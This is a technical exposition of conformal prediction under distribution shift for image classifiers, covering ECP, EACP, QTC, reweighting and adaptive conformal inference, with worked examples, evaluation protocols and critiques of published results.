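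E-values produce very large prediction sets at small error rates. If the calibration scores average 0.30 and the calibration set is large, a label enters at α = 10% when its probability is above $e^{-3}$, or 0.05. At α = 1% the threshold falls to $e^{-30}$, so almost every label enters. Gauthier and colleagues concede that someone with a history of earlier predictions may do better to anticipate a good error rate and use ordinary conformal prediction. This applies to an evaluator with thousands of labelled benchmark images.

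### What remains of these guarantees under a shift

Sarkar and Kuchibhotla assume independent draws from one distribution and leave covariate shift to future work. If the threshold is set using ordinary photographs and the test images are drawings, their band applies only to coverage on photographs.

The band is still useful to an evaluator who has labelled shifted images, because it also applies to coverage measured on the test set. With 10,000 independent test images, the whole measured coverage curve is within 1.4 percentage points of the true curve, with 95% confidence. The evaluator can then look at the whole curve and quote coverage at any threshold. The 95 corrupted copies of one photograph are not independent, so they don't count as separate images toward the 10,000.

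The e-value guarantee also fails, but it fails by an amount that one can calculate. With a large calibration set and one fixed α, the same argument gives

$$P(\text{miss}) \;\lesssim\; \alpha \times \frac{\text{average score on the shifted images}}{\text{average score on the calibration images}} .$$

Halving every true-label probability adds 0.69 to every score. If the calibration scores average 0.30, the shifted scores average 0.99, so the ratio is 3.3 and the guarantee of at most 10% misses weakens to at most 33%. Computing the ratio requires labels from the shifted images, so this method also assesses a shift afterwards.

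A cap on set size still holds under distribution shift because it applies to every image by construction; only the coverage estimate for that cap becomes unreliable. Methods that keep adjusting α need a stream of labelled images and have a different kind of guarantee.

### RAPS penalties

Besides α, RAPS has two settings: the penalty $\lambda$ and the rank $k_{\text{reg}}$ where the penalty starts. Kasa and Taylor used $\lambda = 0.01$ and $k_{\text{reg}} = 5$ for convolutional networks, and $\lambda = 0.1$ and $k_{\text{reg}} = 2$ for transformers. With a RAPS threshold of 1, these values limit a set to 104 labels for a ResNet and 11 for a transformer. A difference between the two families' RAPS results can therefore come from the penalty as well as the networks.

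The penalty is normally meant to keep sets small on ordinary images, most of which are easy. Under a shift, more true labels rank far down, where the penalty excludes them. An evaluator with labelled shifted images can check this quickly by counting how many true labels rank below the limit. If 15% do, coverage can't exceed 85% at that threshold.

Even without a shift, the RAPS penalty's effect on coverage varies between networks. For a ResNet-152, the largest deviation from target coverage in any of Jang and Lee's difficulty groups was 0.060 with APS and 0.273 with RAPS. For one vision transformer, ViT-B-16, RAPS did slightly better, with a deviation of 0.045 compared with 0.065 for APS. RAPS was worse than APS on seven of the nine networks, so a penalty that works on one network needs to be checked again on another.

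### Choosing the smallest set

Computing THR, APS and RAPS sets at a 90% target and keeping the smallest for each image can reduce coverage well below 90%. Suppose two scores each produce sets that miss the true label on 10 of 100 images, and four of those images are the same. If the set that lacks the true label is always the smaller one when only one set lacks it, keeping the smaller set misses the label on 16 images. With three scores, up to 30% of the sets can miss it. Running each score at a third of the original error rate restores the 90% guarantee but makes the sets larger.

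Choosing one score for all images is far safer. With 25,000 calibration images, applying the band of Sarkar and Kuchibhotla to 100 combinations of score and penalty at once widens the margin only from 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points, so an evaluator can try many settings on unshifted images while losing little coverage.

### Settings chosen on the benchmark

No such calculation bounds the effect of choosing settings on shifted images. The scaling factors in label-free methods have their own settings, such as the quantile and the power in ECP. Scaling THR scores amounts to changing α, so a researcher who picks a power because it gave 90% coverage on ImageNet-R has used the ImageNet-R labels to pick an error rate.

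In the invented table, someone who tunes α on the halved probabilities chooses 6% and can report 90% coverage on them. The same setting covers 80% on the quartered probabilities, which is the coverage a user with a new kind of damage should expect.

Adding test sets helps less if the researcher saw all of them while tuning. A rule with two or three free settings can come close to 90% coverage on a handful of benchmarks and still miss that target under other shifts. The results should at least show how coverage changes at neighbouring values of each setting. If doubling the power moves coverage by 15 percentage points, coverage depends more on the chosen value than on the idea behind the method.

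### Which corruptions to reserve

With ImageNet-C, an evaluator can tune on some shifts and test on others. Researchers usually divide its 19 corruptions into 15 main ones and four extras: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (a weather corruption) and saturation (a digital one). The extras are the natural choice for tuning, but an evaluator should confirm their intended use in the benchmark's documentation.

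The extra corruptions resemble some of the main ones. Speckle noise looks much like Gaussian noise, so tuning a method on speckle noise is close to tuning it on Gaussian noise. A harder test is to tune and test on separate categories, for example tuning on noise and blur and testing on weather and digital corruptions, and then to repeat the test with the categories swapped.

The choice of corruption can decide the result. In Kasa and Taylor, the THR coverage of the ResNet-50, averaged over the five severities, was 0.827 for brightness but only about 0.5 for motion blur, contrast and Gaussian noise, so settings that restore coverage under brightness would be far too weak for the other three. The exact name of the corruption matters too, because the paper's severity-by-severity results list "Gaussian blur" where its averages list "Gaussian noise", though the numbers match.

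A protocol that keeps tuning and testing apart could run as follows:

1. Choose the main error rate from the cost of a miss, add two or three others, and write them down together with any limit on set size.
2. Divide the photographs into calibration, tuning and test groups before corrupting any of them.
3. Reserve some corruptions for tuning, and apply them only to the tuning photographs.
4. List the settings to try for each method and the rule for choosing among them, such as the smallest sets with a gap of at most two points on the worst reserved corruption. Give every method a similar number of trials.
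5. Compute the final thresholds from the calibration photographs, which have played no part so far.
6. Run each method once on the remaining corruptions, on natural shifts such as ImageNet-R or iWildCam, and on unshifted images.
7. Report the reserved corruptions separately from the rest, and list every setting tried, including the ones that failed.

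## Testing methods that adapt to unlabelled images

People who apply a classifier to a new kind of image usually have plenty of those images but no labels for them. Several methods use the unlabelled images to loosen the threshold or update the base model. None can guarantee coverage under every shift, because the same unlabelled images are compatible with different labels. An evaluation therefore has to show on which shifts the corrections are roughly right and how badly they fail on the others.

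### ECP and the entropy of the test images

ECP (entropy-scaled conformal prediction), by Kasa and colleagues, infers the size of the correction from how widely the base model spreads its probabilities. It measures this spread for each image by the *prediction entropy*,

$$h(x) = -\sum_{y=1}^{K} \hat p(y \mid x)\,\ln \hat p(y \mid x) .$$

The entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability and $\ln K$ when all $K$ labels are equally likely. An even spread over $e^h$ labels has an entropy of $h$. The invented dog photograph, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05, has an entropy of 1.30. Its badly blurred version has an entropy of 1.61, about the maximum for five labels.

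ECP then works as follows:

1. Compute the threshold $\tau$ from labelled calibration images, exactly as in SplitCP.
2. Compute the entropy of every unlabelled test image.
3. Take the $1-\alpha$ quantile of these entropies and call it $u$. With a 90% target, nine in ten test images have an entropy of at most $u$.
4. Multiply every score by $\max(1,u)$ in the linear version, or by its square in the squared version, and keep the labels whose scaled score reaches $\tau$.

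In terms of the original probabilities, the set is

$$C(x) = \Big\{\,y : \hat p(y \mid x) \ge \frac{\tau}{\max(1,u)^r}\,\Big\}, \qquad r = 1 \text{ or } 2 ,$$

so ECP picks another point on SplitCP's coverage-size curve. The maximum with 1 ensures that its sets are never smaller than SplitCP's.

The correction is limited because entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of labels. With 1,000 labels, the maximum is $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$, so linear scaling can divide the threshold by at most 6.9 and squared scaling by at most 48. To reach these limits, the model would have to assign almost exactly equal probabilities to all the labels on at least a tenth of the test images. With ten labels, the limits are 2.3 and 5.3.

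The earlier examples started with a threshold of 0.11. If blur cuts every true-label probability to a quarter, the threshold must also fall to a quarter. Linear scaling does that only if $u = 4$, as when probability is spread evenly over about 55 labels. Squared scaling needs only $u = 2$, or about seven labels. In the example where four of 20 images had lost nearly all their true-label probability, 90% coverage requires a threshold of 0.001, a 110-fold reduction that neither version can achieve.

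### Settings hidden in the entropy

Kasa and colleagues used labelled shifted images to find which power of $u$ best matched the factor that would have restored the target coverage. The best power was between 1 and 2 for mild and moderate shifts and higher for ImageNet-R. They also varied the quantile and found that $1-\alpha$ worked well on all but the most severe shifts. The choices of power and quantile therefore drew on labels from the benchmarks in the results, even though ECP itself runs without labels.

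The threshold also depends on the unit of entropy. Entropy computed with base-2 logarithms is 1.44 times as large as entropy computed with natural logarithms. Wherever $u$ is above 1 in both units, switching to base 2 lowers the threshold by a further factor of 1.44 with linear scaling and 2.08 with squared scaling. Two implementations of "ECP" can return sets of quite different sizes, so a report should state the base of the logarithm, the power and the quantile.

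ECP also never compares the test images' entropy with that of the calibration images. If a base model is often uncertain about ordinary photographs, $u$ can exceed 1 without any shift, and the sets grow unnecessarily. The results for slightly brightened photographs suggest that this happens. SplitCP covered 0.88 of them and squared ECP covered 0.94, at a target of 0.90. An evaluator should run ECP on unshifted images first and take any excess into account when judging its gains under shift.

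Entropy did better than two alternatives that Kasa and colleagues examined. The variance of the label probabilities usually fell under a shift, which would wrongly suggest that the model had become more certain. One minus the highest probability rose, but it can't exceed 1, so scaling the scores by it in the same way would leave them all unchanged.

### EACP and the updated base model

EACP (entropy base-adapted conformal prediction) adds test-time adaptation. It updates the base model with ETA, a method that Niu and colleagues published in 2022:

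1. Take a batch of unlabelled test images, 64 at a time in the ImageNet experiments.
2. Leave out images whose outputs resemble those of earlier images, and give low-entropy images more weight.
3. Change the model's parameters by one small step that lowers the weighted entropy.
4. Form prediction sets as in ECP, with the updated model's probabilities and the original threshold.

A more confident model has a lower $u$, which reduces the scaling factor and tends to shrink the sets. The effect on coverage depends on which labels gain probability. If the update moves probability towards the true labels, the whole coverage-size curve improves, but entropy can fall just as much when the update moves probability towards wrong labels.

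The update also undermines the original guarantee, even when there is no shift. The calibration scores come from the old model and the test scores from the new one, so they are no longer exchangeable. Kasa and colleagues acknowledge this and offer both methods without a statistical guarantee.

### Fixed shifts, read as curves

The table gives coverage at a 90% target, with labels per set in brackets. The base model is a ResNet-50, except on FMoW, which uses a DenseNet-121 (another convolutional network). The ECP and EACP figures here and in the comparisons below come from the June 2024 version of the paper. *Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (Kasa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the later conference version, presents the same two methods and is the better source for exact values.

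| Test set | SplitCP | ETA alone | ECP, linear | ECP, squared | EACP, linear | EACP, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.81 (2.5) | 0.81 (2.5) | 0.86 (4.2) | 0.91 (7.6) | 0.86 (4.5) | 0.91 (8.7) |
| ImageNet-R | 0.50 (3.4) | 0.62 (3.0) | 0.61 (9.1) | 0.72 (23.3) | 0.71 (6.8) | 0.80 (16.1) |
| ImageNet-A | 0.03 (3.4) | 0.05 (3.6) | 0.10 (7.4) | 0.27 (15.1) | 0.14 (8.7) | 0.30 (10.1 or 19.1) |
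| iWildCam | 0.84 (3.9) | 0.84 (3.8) | 0.84 (3.8) | 0.88 (5.5) | 0.84 (3.7) | 0.89 (5.6) |
| RxRx1 | 0.84 (82) | 0.87 (100) | 0.87 (105) | 0.90 (137) | 0.90 (133) | 0.93 (177) |
| FMoW | 0.87 (6.2) | 0.87 (6.5) | 0.93 (10.3) | 0.96 (15.3) | 0.93 (11.1) | 0.94 (16.4) |

SplitCP and the two versions of ECP give three points on the fixed model's curve. ETA alone and the two versions of EACP give three points on the adapted model's curve, if one entropy quantile applies to the whole test set. Comparing the curves separates the effect of a better model from the effect of a looser threshold.

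On ImageNet-R, adaptation gave a much better trade-off between coverage and set size. Squared ECP covered 0.72 with an average of 23.3 labels per set, while linear EACP covered 0.71 with 6.8. These results are comparable despite the different powers, because the power only selects a point on each method's curve. ETA alone matched the coverage of linear ECP with a third of the labels. The best version of EACP was still ten percentage points below the target coverage.

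Adaptation gave no such gain on ImageNet-V2. Both squared versions reached 0.91 coverage, ECP with 7.6 labels per set and EACP with 8.7. Rounding could account for part of the difference, since an extra point of coverage adds about 0.7 labels at that level. Adaptation made little difference on iWildCam and RxRx1, and on FMoW squared ECP had higher coverage and smaller sets than squared EACP.

No single power works for every shift. Even linear scaling overshot on FMoW, while squared scaling was about right on ImageNet-V2 and RxRx1, and neither was enough on ImageNet-R. Without labels, a user can't tell which case applies.

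In the table, linear ECP averaged 3.8 labels on iWildCam and SplitCP averaged 3.9. This difference must be noise, because ECP can never return smaller sets than SplitCP from the same model and threshold. Differences of a tenth of a label on that dataset therefore can't be distinguished from noise.

Kasa and colleagues also tested a much cruder baseline, which adds labels to the set until their probabilities sum to 0.90 and uses no calibration. Under the severe shift of ImageNet-R, it reached 0.69 coverage with 20.9 labels, close to the figure of about 19 on ECP's curve at that coverage. Under the mild shift of ImageNet-V2, it needed 11.7 labels for 0.88 coverage, roughly twice as many as ECP would. Calibration therefore helped under the mild shift but made almost no difference under the severe one.

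### A gain confined to ResNets

The improvement on ImageNet-R depended on the type of network. With a ResNet-152, coverage rose from 0.71 with squared ECP to 0.79 with squared EACP, while the average set grew from 15.3 to 17.3 labels. With ViT-B, coverage rose only from 0.78 to 0.79, and the average set shrank from 8.3 to 8.0 labels. ETA alone raised ViT-B's coverage only from 0.58 to 0.59.

The cause may be batch normalisation, a step inside ResNets that rescales signals using averages over many images. During adaptation, those averages can come from the shifted images, which corrects some of the shift before any entropy minimisation. ViTs don't use batch normalisation. Kasa and colleagues also used the same settings for all networks, and those settings may have suited ResNets better. An evaluator can separate these causes by testing a ResNet that updates only its averages.

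### ImageNet-A and its conflicting figures

On ImageNet-A, no version came near the target with a ResNet-50. Some failure was inevitable because that network was used to select the images. Squared ECP enlarged the sets from 3.4 to 15.1 labels on ImageNet-A and from 3.4 to 23.3 on ImageNet-R, so entropy apparently gave a smaller correction on ImageNet-A even though a larger one was needed there. With ViT-B, which played no part in the selection, squared ECP raised coverage on ImageNet-A from 0.47 to 0.76.

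The 2024 paper gives two set sizes for squared EACP with the ResNet-50 on this dataset, 10.1 in the main results and 19.1 in a comparison of networks, both with a coverage of 0.30. Adaptation helped a great deal if the first figure is correct, but hardly at all if the second is.

The 10.1 is very probably a misprint, because 19.1 fits the pattern in the other ImageNet results. Linear scaling divides the threshold by $u$, and squared scaling divides it by $u$ again. In those other results, the two divisions increased the average set size by similar factors. On ImageNet-R, the fixed model's sets grew 2.7-fold and then 2.6-fold, and the adapted model's grew 2.3-fold and then 2.4-fold. On ImageNet-A, the fixed model's sets grew 2.2-fold and then 2.0-fold. The adapted model's sets grew 2.4-fold with the first division. The second division would have increased them another 2.2-fold if the final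 size was 19.1, but only 1.2-fold if it was 10.1.

Squared ECP averaged 204 labels on ImageNet-A in a supplementary experiment that replaced ETA with Tent, a simpler kind of entropy minimisation. SplitCP and ECP use neither method, so their results should have stayed the same, and on the other five datasets they nearly did. On ImageNet-A, however, SplitCP's results also changed. Its coverage rose from 0.03 to 0.07, and its average set size fell from 3.4 labels to 1.5. A misprint in one cell can't explain both methods' changes. The whole ImageNet-A row probably comes from a different model or set-up and shouldn't be compared with the main results.

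### Coverage at each severity of ImageNet-C

The next table shows the ResNet-50's coverage on four corruptions. The arrows go from the mildest severity to the harshest. ECP and EACP both use squared scaling.

| Corruption | SplitCP | ETA alone | ECP | EACP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.88 → 0.78 | 0.88 → 0.84 | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.93 |
| Contrast | 0.83 → 0.09 | 0.87 → 0.63 | 0.93 → 0.60 | 0.93 → 0.87 |
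| Gaussian noise | 0.79 → 0.07 | 0.86 → 0.54 | 0.92 → 0.38 | 0.93 → 0.84 |
| Motion blur | 0.83 → 0.27 | 0.86 → 0.68 | 0.94 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.89 |

EACP's coverage stayed at 0.90 or above through the fourth severity on all four corruptions. ECP maintained its coverage at the mild severities but then lost it. At the middle severity, it covered 0.89 under contrast, 0.86 under motion blur and 0.80 under Gaussian noise. The 0.86 reported for ECP under noise at the fourth severity is probably a misprint, because it is higher than the value at the third, while SplitCP's coverage halved between the two.

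At the harshest severity, updating the model with ETA alone gave coverage as high as or higher than scaling the scores with ECP on contrast, noise and motion blur. Kasa and colleagues report that ETA also consistently gave small sets. Under contrast, ETA raised coverage from 0.09 to 0.63, and scaling the scores as well added another 24 points. The uncalibrated baseline reached 0.76 under contrast, also higher than ECP's 0.60.

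The paper doesn't list set sizes beside these coverages, so readers can't tell how much of EACP's lead over ETA comes from anything other than looser thresholds. An evaluator repeating the experiment should record both coverage and set size at every severity.

### QTC: confidence compared with a baseline

Quantile thresholded confidence (QTC), by Yilmaz and Heckel, also changes only the threshold, but it compares the base model's *confidence* on the test images with its confidence on the original ones. Confidence is the highest probability the model assigns to any class for an image. From the change in confidence, QTC estimates the error rate $\beta$ at which SplitCP should calibrate on the original images to reach the target coverage on the test images.

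Suppose the target is 90%. An invented case goes like this:

1. Find the confidence below which 10% of the shifted images fall, say 0.30. If 4% of the original images fall below it, the first estimate of $\beta$ is 4%.
2. Find the confidence below which 90% of the original images fall, say 0.99. If 5% of the shifted images reach it, the other estimate is 5%.
3. Take the smaller estimate, here 4%.
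4. Compute the threshold from the labelled original images at an error rate of 4%.

Without a shift, both estimates are close to 10%, so QTC barely changes the threshold. ECP lacks this property. QTC also has no fixed limit on set size, because $\beta$ can fall to zero, and every set then includes every label.

Yilmaz and Heckel tested QTC in 2022 on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, with a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121. Their prediction sets could contain any of the 1,000 labels, even on ImageNet-R. QTC nearly closed the coverage gap in their plots for THR at a 90% target. It also helped at a range of other targets and with APS. They don't tabulate the recalibrated coverages, which limits how precisely QTC can be compared with ECP.

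The regression methods were trained on 90 versions of ImageNet-C to predict the right threshold from summaries of confidence. They did clearly worse on the natural shifts than QTC, which needs no training. A relation between confidence and the right threshold that holds across artificial corruptions may therefore fail on drawings or re-collected photographs.

The first estimate depends on images with low confidence, and there are often few of these because neural networks tend to give most images a confidence near 1. The other estimate fails when the 90% mark of the original images is at or near 1. Yilmaz and Heckel found such a case on DomainNet, when the shift was from photographs to infographics. Their ResNet-101, trained on unlabelled target images as well as on the source, was very confident about nearly every image. The high-confidence estimate did not improve coverage there, while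 full QTC still narrowed the gap considerably.

They compared QTC on the same data with two methods that reweight the calibration images. Simple reweighting did best when those images came from all six DomainNet styles, including infographics, but QTC was slightly better when they were all photographs. The other reweighting method, which gives a stricter kind of guarantee, returned nearly all the labels at coverage targets above 90%.

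Yilmaz and Heckel also prove that the first estimate reaches the target coverage in one simple model with two labels. The classifier uses a reliable cue and an unreliable one, and under the shift the unreliable cue points to the wrong label more often. The classifier is less confident on images whose cues conflict than on similar images whose cues agree, so the extra errors can be detected without labels. The theorem covers error rates below the classifier's own error rate on the original data. It shows that confidence can be enough to reach the target coverage under a shift built so that lower confidence accompanies more mistakes.

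### Reconstruction error, transport and mixtures

Three methods from 2025 use other evidence from the unlabelled images. WQLCP, by Alijani and Najjaran, scales the scores by a second network's reconstruction error, as their first method does, and also reweights the calibration scores by comparing errors on calibration and test images. Because the reconstruction error doesn't come from the classifier, it can reveal a shift even when the classifier is overconfident. The drawback is that an image can be hard to reconstruct but easy to classify. This may explain why, in tests by Siahkali and colleagues, WQLCP returned sets containing nearly every label for mildly altered MNIST digits.

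Reweighting changes the threshold by letting some calibration images count more. In the opening example with 19 scores, the threshold was 0.11, the second-lowest. Suppose the four lowest-scoring images resemble the new ones and count three times each. The total weight is then 27. Rejecting the lowest score, 0.04, would already give up 3/27, or 11%, so the threshold has to fall to 0.04. (The calculation leaves out the small extra weight that an exact method reserves for the new image.)

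Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, approach the coverage loss through *optimal transport*, the theory of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. For true-label scores between 0 and 1, the average distance that the calibration scores would have to move is

$$W = \int_0^1 \big|F_{\text{test}}(t) - F_{\text{cal}}(t)\big|\,dt ,$$

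where $F(t)$ is the share of scores below $t$. At a threshold of $t$, the difference inside the bars is the change in the miss rate, so $W$ is the average size of that change over all thresholds. Weights that bring the two distributions closer together reduce the average.

A small average doesn't guarantee a small change at the one threshold in use. $F_{\text{test}}$ also depends on the true labels of the test images, so a method without labels has to use a bound or an estimate instead. An evaluator should use labelled shifted images to check how far that bound or estimate is from the real distribution.

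Wang and colleagues instead assume that the shift changes only the proportions of different kinds of image. Their methods provably adapt to such a change without being told which kind each image is. Suppose SplitCP's prediction sets miss the true label for 5% of images of an easy kind and 30% of images of a hard kind. If 80% of the images are easy, the overall miss rate is 10%. If the two kinds are equally common, it rises to 17.5%, although neither kind has changed. If a method can estimate the new proportions from unlabelled images, it can reweight the calibration images to match.

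"Subpopulation shift" has another meaning in the BREEDS benchmarks that Yilmaz and Heckel used. There, the class "domestic cat" contains tiger cats and Egyptian cats in the calibration data, and Persian and Siamese cats in the test data. Changing the proportions of the calibration data cannot reproduce this shift, because the test breeds are absent from it. APS lost 22 points of coverage on one of these benchmarks. Good results on new proportions don't show that a mixture method will work on new subpopulations, so an evaluation should include both.

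| Method | Evidence from unlabelled images | What changes | A case likely to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECP | Entropy | Threshold | Confident mistakes |
| EACP | Entropy | Base model and threshold | An update that reinforces mistakes |
| QTC | Top-label probability, against the original images | Threshold | Confidence that rises as accuracy falls |
| WQLCP | Reconstruction error | Threshold | Odd-looking images that are easy to classify |
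| Optimal transport | Distance between score distributions | Weights of calibration images | A poor stand-in for the missing true-label scores |
| Subpopulation method | Mix of known kinds of image | Weights of calibration images | Kinds absent from the calibration set |

### What reruns of ECP add

In the reruns by Siahkali and colleagues, ECP's coverage fell well below the target on CIFAR-10 under the middle shift and exceeded it on CIFAR-100 under the mildest shift.

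The number of labels is one likely reason. An entropy of 1 corresponds to an even spread over about three labels, and values above 1 are common with 100 classes but much rarer with ten. If $u$ stays below 1, ECP makes no correction, however much coverage has fallen. But the number of labels can't be the whole explanation, because ECP's coverage was on target for MNIST digits under the middle shift, and MNIST also has ten labels.

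*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* also reruns ECP to compare it with its own method for a fixed base model, but the comparison needs checking before anyone relies on it because the paper's formula for ECP differs from the original. The entropy lacks its minus sign, which makes it zero or negative, so the maximum with 1 would always be 1 and ECP would be identical to SplitCP. The formula also keeps labels whose scaled score is at or below the threshold. Under that rule, multiplying by a number above 1 would add labels, as ECP is meant to do, if the score is $-\hat p$, but would remove them if it is $1-\hat p$.

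The errors may be only in the text, and a quick test can show whether they are also in the code. On the same images, correct ECP sets must contain every label in the SplitCP sets, and at least some must be larger when $u$ is well above 1. Any rerun of ECP should pass this test before its results are used as evidence against the method.

### When the base model is confident and wrong

The worst case for most of these methods is a base model that makes more mistakes and is more confident in them. The entropy of its predictions is low, so ECP makes no correction and the sets stay small. Users therefore can't tell from the set sizes that the model is making more mistakes.

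QTC can do worse here than leaving the threshold unchanged, because it can tighten a threshold that is already too strict. Suppose the confidence below which 10% of the shifted images fall rises to 0.55, and 18% of the original images are below 0.55. Suppose also that 16% of the shifted images reach the confidence below which 90% of the original images fall. QTC's two estimates are then 18% and 16%, and it sets the threshold for an error rate of 16%.

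Entropy minimisation can make a model confidently wrong, which ECP can't detect. In an example with ten labels and a test set of similar images, the base model gives a wrong label probability 0.40, the true label 0.20 and each of the rest 0.05, for an entropy of 1.89. With $\tau = 0.11$, linear ECP lowers the threshold to 0.058, and the set contains the wrong label and the true one. An update then moves the probabilities to 0.94 for the wrong label and 0.05 for the true one, with 0.01 shared among the others. The entropy falls to 0.27, as the update is designed to achieve. The scaling factor drops to 1, which returns the threshold to 0.11, and the set contains only the wrong label.

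In the extreme, a model that assigns probability 1 to the same label for every image has zero entropy. Its sets always contain one label, and with 1,000 equally common classes they cover 0.1% of the images.

Kasa and colleagues tested Tent, which minimises entropy without ETA's weighting. On iWildCam, it reduced the average set from 3.5 labels to 2.6 and coverage from 0.83 to 0.81. On FMoW, it reduced the average set from 6.3 labels to 5.7 and coverage from 0.87 to 0.85. The changes on both datasets are small, but an observer without labels would have taken the smaller sets for an improvement. Kasa and colleagues criticise the sets from ETA alone because they stay small even when coverage is far below the target.

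Labelled test data can expose such failures before a method goes into use. The checks below also help to locate the cause.

1. Run the complete method on unshifted test images. Coverage should be close to the target and set size close to SplitCP's. A large excess means that the method reacts to ordinary uncertainty.
2. Test all four combinations of fixed or updated model with scaled or unscaled scores. This shows which part produces a gain and which part does damage.
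3. Compare average confidence with accuracy before and after adaptation. If confidence rises from 55% to 80% while accuracy goes from 50% to 52%, the update has mainly made the model surer of its mistakes.
4. Measure coverage on the quarter of shifted images with the lowest entropy. Low coverage there means that entropy is missing the failures. Use the original model's entropy to choose these images, so that the update can't change the group.
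5. Count how often the updated model predicts each label. A sharp rise in one label's share, with no reason to expect more images of that class, suggests a collapse. This check needs no labels.
6. Pass labelled unshifted photographs through the updated model. If accuracy or coverage has dropped, the model has lost something it could do before.
7. Multiply the base model's raw outputs by two before calibration and testing, which makes its probabilities more extreme without changing their order. If a method's coverage on shifted images changes much more than SplitCP's, its correction depends heavily on how confident this particular network happens to be.
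8. Apply oracle recalibration to both the original and the updated model. If the updated model needs larger sets for 90% coverage, adaptation has damaged the curve. If it needs smaller ones and the method still misses the target, the threshold is at fault.

In deployment, a small labelled sample is more useful than any of the unlabelled signals. If true coverage were 60%, coverage measured on 100 randomly chosen images from the new conditions would fall between about 50% and 70% in 95% of samples, well below a 90% target. A hundred labels are too few to detect a three-point gap, but enough to detect that a model has become confident and wrong.

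## Methods that learn from each label on a changing stream

Some deployments supply far more than a hundred labels. If a worker checks every item after a camera photographs it, the true label arrives shortly after the prediction set, and a program can use it to correct the threshold for the next image. Methods that do this can keep average coverage close to the target over a long stream no matter how the images change, so average coverage is a weak test of how good they are.

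### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed the best-known of these methods, adaptive conformal inference (ACI). The target error rate $\alpha$ stays where the evaluator fixed it before the test. ACI adjusts a separate working error rate $\alpha_t$, which sets the threshold for image $t$:

1. Form the prediction set for image $t$ as in SplitCP, but at error rate $\alpha_t$.
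2. Observe the true label, and let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the set missed it and 0 if not.
3. Update the working rate with a fixed step size $\gamma$:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

With a 90% coverage target, each hit raises the working rate by $0.1\gamma$ and each miss lowers it by $0.9\gamma$, so nine hits cancel one miss. A working rate below 0 puts every label in the set, and one above 1 leaves the set empty.

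The next table gives a worked example with five images and $\gamma = 0.02$. The thresholds come from the 99 invented calibration images used earlier to show the effect of lowering α. The eighth-lowest score among those images is 0.08.

| Image | Working rate | Threshold | True-label probability | Result | Next working rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.11 | 0.45 | Hit | 0.102 |
| 2 | 0.102 | 0.11 | 0.05 | Miss | 0.084 |
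| 3 | 0.084 | 0.08 | 0.07 | Miss | 0.066 |
| 4 | 0.066 | 0.06 | 0.13 | Hit | 0.068 |
| 5 | 0.068 | 0.06 | 0.10 | Hit | 0.070 |

The set for image 5 contains the true label only because the two misses lowered the threshold. At the original threshold of 0.11, image 5 would have been a third miss.

### The bound on average error

Adding up the updates for $T$ images cancels all the working rates in between:

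$$\alpha_{T+1} - \alpha_1 = \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha - \text{err}_t), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \big|\text{miss rate} - \alpha\big| = \frac{|\alpha_{T+1}-\alpha_1|}{\gamma T}.$$

In the example, the working rate fell by 0.03, and $0.03/(0.02 \times 5) = 0.30$. This matches the observed miss rate of 2 in 5, which is 0.30 above the target.

The working rate can't drift far. Once it is below 0, the set contains every label, so the next result is a hit and the rate rises. Once it is above 1, the set is empty and the rate falls. A single step is smaller than $\gamma$, so the rate always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Gibbs and Candès therefore obtain

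$$\big|\text{miss rate} - \alpha\big| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

for any sequence of images whatsoever. With a starting rate of 0.10 and their step size of 0.005, the bound is 0.18 after 1,000 images and 0.018 after 10,000.

The bound is much looser than necessary when prediction sets miss the true label too often. The 0.9 in the numerator is how far the working rate can rise, and it rises when there are too few misses. Too many misses lower the rate, but it can fall by only 0.105, so the miss rate exceeds the target by at most 0.021 after 1,000 images and 0.002 after 10,000. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) gives the same limit as a count. At these settings, ACI never has more than 21 misses beyond one in ten images.

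### What the bound does not promise

Those 21 extra misses are counted from the start of the stream, so a long easy stretch allows more misses later. Suppose the first 1,000 sets all contain the true label. At $\gamma = 0.005$, the working rate climbs to 0.60. If much harder images follow, the next 134 sets can all miss before the rate drops below 0. Overall coverage is still 88%, although coverage since the change is zero. As with SplitCP, average coverage can also be close to the target while coverage is low for rare classes or blurred images.

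The bound also does not limit set size. The all-or-nothing rule described earlier returns all 1,000 labels for 90% of images and none for the rest, so its sets still average 900 labels. If every tenth set is empty, its coverage is exactly 90% in every window of 100 images, which is steadier than any useful method could achieve.

ACI behaves almost like this rule when the step size is far too large. With $\gamma = 10$ and a starting rate of 0.10, a hit on the first image raises the working rate to 1.1. The next set is therefore empty, and the resulting miss lowers the rate to −7.9. The next eight sets are full and bring the rate back to 0.10. If the first image is a miss instead, nine full sets follow. Either way, nine of the ten sets contain the true label, and the average size is at least 800 labels.

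The update partly ensures average coverage near 90% on a long stream, so reaching that figure mainly confirms that the code works. Set size is the main measure of quality, provided the evaluator also reports the shares of empty and full sets and checks coverage within shorter stretches.

### SAOCP and coverage in every interval

Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, wanted good performance in every stretch of the stream. They use a score for which low values mean a good fit, as in APS, and adjust the threshold directly. For image $t$, let $S_t$ be the true label's score, which is the lowest threshold that would have included it. A threshold $q$ then has the loss

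$$\ell_t(q) = \max\{(1-\alpha)(S_t-q),\ \alpha(q-S_t)\}.$$

At a 90% target, a threshold that is too low incurs nine times the loss of one that is too high by the same distance. *Regret* is the total loss minus the loss of the best single threshold chosen in hindsight. The all-or-nothing rule uses a threshold of 1 for nine out of every ten images and 0 for the other. If every true label has a score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule's average loss is 0.09 per image, while a constant threshold of 0.5 has no loss, so the rule's regret grows in proportion to the length of the stream.

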